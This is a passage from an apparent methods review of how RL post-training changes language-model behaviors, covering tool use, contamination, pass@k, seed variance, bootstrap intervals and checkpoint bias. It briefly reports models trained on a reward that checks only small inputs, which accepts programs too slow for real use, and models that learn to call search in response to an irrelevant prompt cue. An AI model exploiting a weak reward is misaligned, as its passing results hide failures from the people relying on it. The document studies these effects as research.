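One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, but only the 28.0% in its text fits the model's overall accuracy.

Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it reasoned in code, and correct rewards made it use code less. Averaged over the rewards that changed how the model reasoned, 93.9% of its accuracy gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that correct rewards steer Qwen2.5-7B away from code while random and format rewards have little effect, and that Llama almost never writes code before or after training. The claim that "RL teaches models to reason in code" could therefore look true for a close relative of Qwen2.5-7B, but false for Qwen2.5-7B itself and irrelevant to Llama.

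These experiments measure written code, not tool calls, but they are relevant to ToRL, which also started from Qwen2.5-Math models and reported a rise in code. A ToRL run with random rewards would show how much of that rise depended on rewarding correct answers.

### Searching the earlier training data

Researchers still disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math improves under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists three explanations: clipping, contamination (test problems in the training data), and the strength of the starting model. As evidence for contamination, it cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly hypothesizes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers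 instead of reasoning.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that its training problems come from collections that are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This makes contaminated training problems less likely, but a model that has memorized the test problems could still gain on the test. Results on newer problems fit the contamination explanation better. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, training with rewards other than answer correctness changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

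*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the prompt format used in RL substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen base models. The starting score is therefore probably too low, and part of the measured gain may be the model recovering accuracy it lost to an unsuitable prompt.

A model's ability to complete test problems from memory is evidence that it memorized those problems, but doesn't show where its behaviors came from. To find the source of a behavior, researchers would have to search the training data for examples of it. Kou and colleagues' work on "wait" came close by identifying the training stage at which the word became common. Finding examples shows where the model could have learned the behavior, but showing that there are none requires access to all of the data, which few developers provide.

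### Pass@k and the starting model's reach

Another way to look for something new is to ask whether RL lets a model solve problems that the starting model cannot. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled rollouts is correct. From *n* rollouts with *c* correct ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rollouts from *n*. With two correct rollouts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 79%.

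Comparing the starting and trained models at small and large *k* distinguishes greater reliability on problems the starting model could already solve from the ability to solve new ones. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, the trained model's chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 55 points higher at *k* = 1 but only 4 points higher at *k* = 64, because the starting model usually succeeds at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the rate from 0% to 5%, the gap grows from 5 points at *k* = 1 to 96 points at *k* = 64.

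*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on static math, programming and visual tasks, where the model answers without interacting with an environment. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the starting models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

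A high pass@k in math could come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained models' outputs were also less varied, but raising the sampling temperature to compensate did not close the pass@k gap with the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes models more reliable on problems their base models can already solve, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can help them solve new ones. They suggest that training with many turns of interaction might give a different result.

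Adding a tool does not necessarily mean that RL will expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *Learning to Use Tools*, one RL method raised the pass@1 of a model with a calculator from 35.8% to 56.6%, but raised its pass@16 only from 73.7% to 74.0%.

### PASS@(k,T) on search tasks

Some questions require a chain of tool calls, as in the search for an architect's birth year. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the number of interaction rounds as well as the number of rollouts. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of *k* rollouts is correct when each has at most *T* rounds of interaction with the environment.

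Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same 200 questions. One was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with a reward for the right answer, and the other was fine-tuned on one expert trace per question. The table counts the test problems solved at least once in 64 rollouts, with up to five rounds of searching on the two kinds of search question.

| Test set (100 problems each) | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL | Solved only by RL / only by starting model |
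|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions (two independent searches) | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge questions (the second search depends on the first) | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On bridge questions, the starting model scored slightly higher than the RL model at *k* = 1, with 36.3% against 33.5%. The curves crossed near *k* = 4, and the RL model led by four points at *k* = 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on tasks that require combining searches, while matched fine-tuning shrank it.

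The evidence for expansion is weak. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur about 22% of the time. The math problems show roughly how large the noise is, since neither version had trained on math. Under RL, three problems switched in each direction. The fine-tuned model gained five, more than the net gain of four that supports the main claim. After 850 steps instead of 1,000, the RL model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model.

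The starting model may also be able to solve a problem that it failed in all 64 rollouts. By the rule of three, its success rate could be up to about 4.7%. If both models solved a problem 1% of the time, the problem would have a 25% chance of counting as solved only by the RL-trained model and the same chance of counting as solved only by the starting model.

The contrast with fine-tuning is statistically firmer. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL model missed, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. But the training data were matched only on questions. Fine-tuning used 200 expert traces written to a template, while RL generated 16,000 rollouts. The fine-tuned model's searches became much less varied, with about 15 distinct query sequences per 64 rollouts, compared with 40 for the starting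 model and 46 for the RL model. The narrow demonstrations may have caused the fine-tuned model to miss those questions. Fine-tuning on correct rollouts sampled from the starting model would be a closer match.

The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model at one temperature, with a single tool that searches ten paragraphs per question.

### Solving more tasks without a new behavior

Even a clear gain at large *k* would not show that RL had created a new behavior, because a model can solve more problems by using its existing behaviors more accurately. Zhai and colleagues examined the five bridge questions that only the RL model solved. The starting model usually found the connecting fact in its first search but then wrote a poor second query. The RL model began with nearly the same search and copied the name it needed directly from the result. Neither model gained much from more than two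 rounds. They attribute the difference to RL shifting probability among strategies the starting model already had.

Of the RL model's query sequences, 83.9% did not appear in any of the starting model's 64 rollouts on the same question. The paper lacks a baseline for this apparent novelty, which would be the share of new sequences in a second batch of rollouts from the starting model. That batch would probably contain many unseen sequences too, because the starting model produced about 40 different sequences in the first 64 rollouts.

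Conversely, a model can learn a new behavior, such as rechecking correct answers, without solving any more problems. Researchers can test for the behavior directly by applying the pass@k formula with *c* as the number of rollouts that contain it. This would show whether the starting model produces the behavior given enough attempts, regardless of whether it solves the task.

### Cold starts that decide whether tool use survives

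When RL follows a cold start, the example traces can determine how much the model uses tools afterward. After identical RL, the three fine-tuned models in *PRIOR*, by Hu and colleagues, had call rates of 75%, 21% and 5%. A researcher who saw only one of these runs might conclude that RL encourages tool use or that it discourages it, depending on the run.

The example traces differed in the length of their reasoning as well as the number of calls. Those with one call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before it, while those with four or more averaged only 161 before each call. Hu and colleagues suspected that the models learned to make badly planned calls from the traces with four or more, and that RL then removed these calls because they led to wrong answers. To test the role of reasoning, they fine-tuned on subsets of the traces with four or more calls and repeated the RL. Each subset held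 about a quarter of the original training text, repeated to keep the total amount of fine-tuning similar.

| Examples used for the cold start | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| Full set | 66.2% |
| Random subset | 66.7% |
| Random subset with a similar mix of sources, tools, call numbers and lengths to the selected one | 68.4% |
| Subset with the most reasoning before each call | 69.8% |

The matched random subset is an unusually careful control. It accounts for more than half of the 3.5-point improvement, leaving about 1.4 points for the reasoning itself. A second experiment gives more direct evidence that reasoning contributes. Cutting sentences from the middle of the reasoning before each call, with the rest of the traces unchanged, lowered final accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%.

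The results provide less evidence about why tool use collapsed. Selecting traces with more reasoning did not consistently raise the call rate, which fell from 2.2% to 0.6% on chart questions and rose on two other benchmarks. The clearer change was in how well the model used its calls. On one math benchmark, a judge found that the model trained on the selected traces correctly used the output of a successful program 71.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the model trained on the full set. The selected traces had already given the model an advantage before RL, at 16.0% against 7.7%. Someone comparing only the finished models could have credited RL with a difference that began in the cold start.

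### Calls that follow a cue instead of the task

RL can also teach a model to use a familiar tool in response to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which Python is useful. In some runs they added a cue to every factual question, such as a made-up source label containing "WEB_INDEX". They then tested the model on the same math problems with and without the cue. If the model's tool calls depend only on the task, adding the cue should not change them.

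| Model, tested on grade-school math | Searches with the cue | Searches without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained without the cue | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained with the cue on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% |

The label does not prompt searches in the untrained model, and ordinary training on these questions without cues has little effect. The difference of 39.2 points therefore comes from pairing the cue with factual questions during RL. The model could already search, so RL created a new trigger for an existing behavior.

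Adding code-related cues to the math problems instead caused few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on math stayed roughly flat. The cue's meaning also mattered, because code-related cues added to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The study covers only two tasks and two tools, so other differences between searching and programming could also explain the results that Yang and colleagues link to how well the model had learned each task.

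Penalizing calls that a judge considered unnecessary nearly eliminated the effect, as did weakening the link between cue and task. For one cue, needless searches on harder math problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue appeared only with factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances were with factual questions, and not at all at 70%. Each condition had only one training run of 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

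That cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, which real training prompts often contain. If researchers train a model to search under one prompt format and then test it on other tasks in the same format, they may mistake a response to the format for a general habit of looking things up.

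## Random seeds and checkpoint choice in behavior curves

A difference between a control run and the main run is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. Chance affects reinforcement learning through the order of the problems, the rollouts the model samples and often the starting values of newly added weights. Most of these depend on the random seed, a number that initializes the random number generators. Training again with another seed can produce a model with different behaviors. Any behavior curve, a plot of how often a behavior occurs at successive checkpoints, may therefore depend partly on the seed, including the curves of code use in ToRL and ReTool.

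### Four sources of variation

Suppose a researcher takes the last checkpoint of one run, samples 20 rollouts on each of 100 problems, and finds that the model checks its answer with code in 30% of the 2,000 rollouts. The table lists four reasons the percentage could have been different, with invented standard deviations.

| Source | What could have been different | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
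| Rollouts | The model's attempts at these 100 problems | 0.8 points |
| Problems | Which 100 problems the test contains | 3.0 points |
| Checkpoint | Whether training stopped at step 950 or step 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| Training seed | Which of the recipe's possible runs took place | 5.0 points |

With *m* problems and *k* rollouts per problem, the variance of the measured rate is

σᵣ²/(*mk*) + σₚ²/*m* + σ_c² + σₛ²,

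with the terms in the order of the table. The example assumes that the true rate of checking varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, so σₚ² = 0.09 and σᵣ² = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.12. The four variances add up to a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Sampling ten times as many rollouts per problem would cut the first source from 0.8 points to 0.2, but the total would still be 6.2.

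Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that every checkpoint on a training curve answers the same questions, so the curve's visible jitter doesn't show how it would change with a different set of questions. This omission doesn't matter for a claim about those particular questions, but a claim about the training recipe has to allow for all four sources of noise.

If a judge labels the behavior, its verdicts can also vary from run to run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools on images, ran its judge three times on the same recorded rollouts. The success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9 points across those runs. When agents based on the same two models repeated the tasks from the start, the standard deviations were 0.7 and 1.2 points, so judge noise can be about as large as rollout noise.

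### The cluster bootstrap

A model checks its answer far more often on some problems than on others, so a twentieth rollout on the same problem adds little to an estimate of the model's general rate of checking. In the example, the 2,000 rollouts give an estimate about as precise as one rollout on each of 219 different problems would. A formula that treats the rollouts as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point, but the first two sources alone produce 3.1.

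The cluster bootstrap corrects for this by resampling whole problems. For example, if five problems with eight rollouts each contain 8, 0, 1, 0 and 6 checks, the rate is 15 checks in 40 rollouts, or 37.5%.

1. Group the rollouts by problem.
2. Draw five problems at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. Each problem brings all eight of its rollouts.
3. Compute the rate in the new sample. If the draw contains the first problem twice and leaves out the second, the rate is 23 in 40, or 57.5%.
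4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

The resampled rates have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Resampling individual rollouts instead of problems would lower this to less than 8 points and make the interval misleadingly narrow. Five problems are far too few in practice, because the bootstrap can only draw from those five.

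To compare two checkpoints, the researcher uses the same draw of problems for both and records the difference in rates, which cancels out much of the variation between problems. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming problems. The bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them with separate draws, but a difference of 1.7 standard errors with shared draws. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. This is good evidence that the two trained models differ, but it doesn't establish that the two recipes differ, because resampling problems doesn't measure how results would vary with the training seed.

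### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of math problems, varying the seed used in testing. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The larger figures are probably ranges between the best and worst runs, since independent answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, their advice to average at least ten evaluation runs is sound for small tests, because one problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points.

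*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five models with ten seeds on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Results on single-turn tasks were stable across seeds, but results on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3%, because a small early difference can change all the calls that follow.

Measuring how much training varies requires repeated training runs, because more evaluation runs do not show it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The test questions were fixed and the model always chose the most likely next token, so the spread came from training.

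The paper describes this as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of this size. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The training was also supervised, so the ratio may differ for reinforcement learning.

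One behavior can be stable across seeds while another varies in the same models. The same three models all reasoned in Greek, and their traces were similar in length, at 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A researcher who trained one recipe with the second seed and another with the third could report a difference of 38 points even if the recipes were equivalent.

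The number of seeds needed for each of two recipes is approximately

*n* = 2[(*z*_α + *z*_β)σₛ/Δ]²,

where Δ is the difference to detect and σₛ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, *z*_α + *z*_β is 2.8. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses a σₛ of 5 points and gets 16 seeds for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Verma warns that σₛ has to come from independent runs, not from the movement between checkpoints of one run. The missing answer lines in the Greek models have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so even a 20-point change in that behavior would take 16 seeds per recipe.

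### Repeated reinforcement learning runs

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives the best example of a behavior measured across seeds. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models to write programs, using rewards that differed in the size of the test inputs. A reward based only on small inputs accepts programs that are too slow for large ones. They ran three of these rewards with three seeds each and plotted failure rates over training with bands of one standard deviation.

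| 32-billion-parameter model at step 6,000 | Small inputs only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 61.7 ± 0.5% | 61.6 ± 0.2% |
| Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |

The two rewards led to the same accuracy but different failures. The 8.6-point difference in slow or memory-heavy programs has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 11 points, so three seeds were enough to detect it. These runs had no tools, however. Zheng and colleagues also trained models that call a Python interpreter or work in a terminal, but did not repeat those runs with other seeds.

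In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with their own method and an earlier one, using five seeds for each. Their method averaged 42.8% exactly correct answers and the earlier one 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and theirs scored higher with every seed. On the smallest of the seven test sets, with 125 questions, the standard deviations were 2.6 and 2.8 points.

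They also plot searches per rollout during training and, because the curves for the two methods nearly overlap, conclude that the accuracy gain came from better queries rather than more searches. But they don't report how much the number of searches varies between seeds, so it is unclear whether the curves would overlap as closely in other runs, and the evidence that better queries caused the gain is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself.

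Other careful reports also focus on accuracy. *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, publishes the result for each of its three seeds. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to locate items on a screen, specifies that its seed controls the choice and order of training prompts and the sampling of rollouts. Its three runs differed by at most 0.9 points on any test, but they all started from the same cold-start checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that seeds with a shared starting point do not measure the variation of a full pipeline. Leaving out variation from the cold start is a serious omission for tool use, because the cold start can determine whether a model keeps calling tools at all.

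Repeating a run with the same seed measures the variation that does not come from the seed. *LODESTAR* (2026), a method for selecting answers in question answering, repeated a run this way once, and the score changed by 0.1 points because the hardware and the sampling of rollouts were not perfectly reproducible. Across three different seeds for the order and grouping of the training questions, the score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

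None of these studies reports how the call rate or the rate of a judge-labeled behavior varies between training seeds. Many results have no repeated runs, including those from the released model series in which Kou and colleagues tracked "wait". *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) states that each of its original main results comes from one run with seed 0, and that resuming an interrupted run does not count as a second run. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), which examines why training can collapse in models that use tools, leaves variation across training seeds to future work.

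### How a checkpoint changes the story

Hu and colleagues reran two of their image-reading models with three seeds, but report only accuracy. The cold start on traces with the most reasoning before each call beat the one on the full set of deep tool traces by 3.5 points in the main run and by 2.1 points on average across seeds. Accuracy with the full set had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds. They did not repeat the comparison with the matched random subset across seeds, and chance could easily produce its 1.4-point gap.

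For the call rate, they followed one longer run of each model.

| Training step | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 59.8% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Most reasoning before each call | 58.5% | 36.0% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 8.8% | 19.1% |

At step 16, the second model called tools less often than the first, and someone who looked only at that checkpoint could have concluded that the extra reasoning made the collapse worse. By step 64, the second model's call rate had partly recovered, while the first model's was near zero. If the rates come from the full test of 6,431 questions, sampling noise is well below one percentage point, so the recovery in this run is real, though another seed might not show it.

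Since repeated runs take so much compute, it would be convenient to estimate their variation from the checkpoints of one run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this idea in pretraining. They trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. They then compared four measures of noise on each benchmark: variation between initial weights, between data orders, between all checkpoints of one run, and between its last *n* checkpoints. They express the last as a relative standard deviation,

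√[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²/(*n* − 1)] / *m̄*,

where *m*ᵢ is the score at checkpoint *i* and *m̄* is the mean. It correlated strongly with the other three, with *R*² values of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95. Benchmarks that fluctuate late in a run therefore also tend to vary between runs.

This is useful for finding noisy benchmarks, but it may not work for tool use. The call rate of Hu and colleagues' first model barely changed between steps 48 and 64 because it was already close to zero. We can't tell from that stability whether another run would have kept using tools.

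### Peaks, smoothing and dates

Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the curve biases the result. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed readings lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. If the true call rate stays at 30% throughout training and each reading has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest reading will average about 35.6% and the lowest about 24.4%. Comparing the two would suggest a rise of about 11 points. Errors at neighboring checkpoints are often correlated, which reduces the bias.

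Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy can still bias the measured call rate. If the errors in accuracy and call rate have a correlation of 0.5, the call rate at the most accurate checkpoint will be too high by about 0.9 of its own standard deviations. Verma describes a search agent whose checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions per set. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of problems and measuring it on another.

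Smoothing reduces noise but distorts timing. Suppose a behavior jumps from 0% to 60% between two checkpoints. A centered average over five checkpoints turns the jump into a ramp that begins before the behavior does. A running average that gives 10% weight to each new reading takes seven readings to get past halfway, or 350 steps if the checkpoints are 50 steps apart. Smoothing also makes noise look like a trend, because neighboring points share most of their data. Averaging the last few checkpoints is a good way to estimate the final level, but the curve should show the raw readings.

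Researchers can also pick the most striking behavior after looking at many. If they test 20 independent behaviors at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The R1-Zero paper counted ten reflective words together and then discussed "wait" separately. The spike in "wait" may well be real, but naming that word before training would have made it stronger evidence.

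When a behavior "emerges" depends on the threshold used. If a behavior rises steadily from 0% to 40% over 1,000 steps, it emerges at step 125 by a 5% threshold and at step 500 by a 20% threshold. Averaging over seeds can also hide a sudden change. If three runs jump from 0% to 60% at steps 200, 500 and 800, their average rises by 20 percentage points at each of those steps, which matches none of the runs. A plot should therefore show each run separately.

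### A curve planned before training

Suppose a team wants to know whether its training recipe teaches a model to check answers with code. The following is one design that readers might trust.

1. **Measure.** Before training, the team writes down what counts as a check, names the share of rollouts with a check as the main measure, and lists any others it will report. It publishes all of them, including those that do not change.
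2. **Seeds.** It trains five times with different seeds, repeating the cold start as well if the claim is about the whole recipe. It does the same for the control.
3. **Checkpoints.** It measures steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and names step 1,000 as the end point in advance.
4. **Problems and rollouts.** Every checkpoint attempts the same 200 problems, none of them used in training, eight times each with the same prompt, tools, call limit and temperature.
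5. **Date.** If the team wants to say when the behavior appeared, it fixes a rule beforehand, such as the first of three consecutive checkpoints above 10%, and reports the step for each run.
6. **Intervals.** It computes the rise from step 0 to step 1,000 in each run and bases the main interval on the differences between runs. A cluster bootstrap over problems, applied to the average of the five runs, gives a second interval for the choice of problems.

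If the five rises were 22, 31, 27, 12 and 33 points, the mean would be 25 and the 95% interval would run from about 15 to 35. With more seeds, a bootstrap over seeds is an alternative. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), for example, computes its intervals from ten seeds. With only three, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, so it is better to report the three values.

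Measuring the behaviors takes much less compute than repeating the training. Eleven checkpoints with 1,600 rollouts each make 17,600 rollouts per run, about as many as ToRL used in nine training steps. Zheng and colleagues' tool-use runs with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 4,600 GPU-hours each, so a team may have enough compute for five seeds only on a smaller model. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments without tools, accuracy varied more between seeds at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion, so the spread in a small model is only a rough guide to the spread in a large one.
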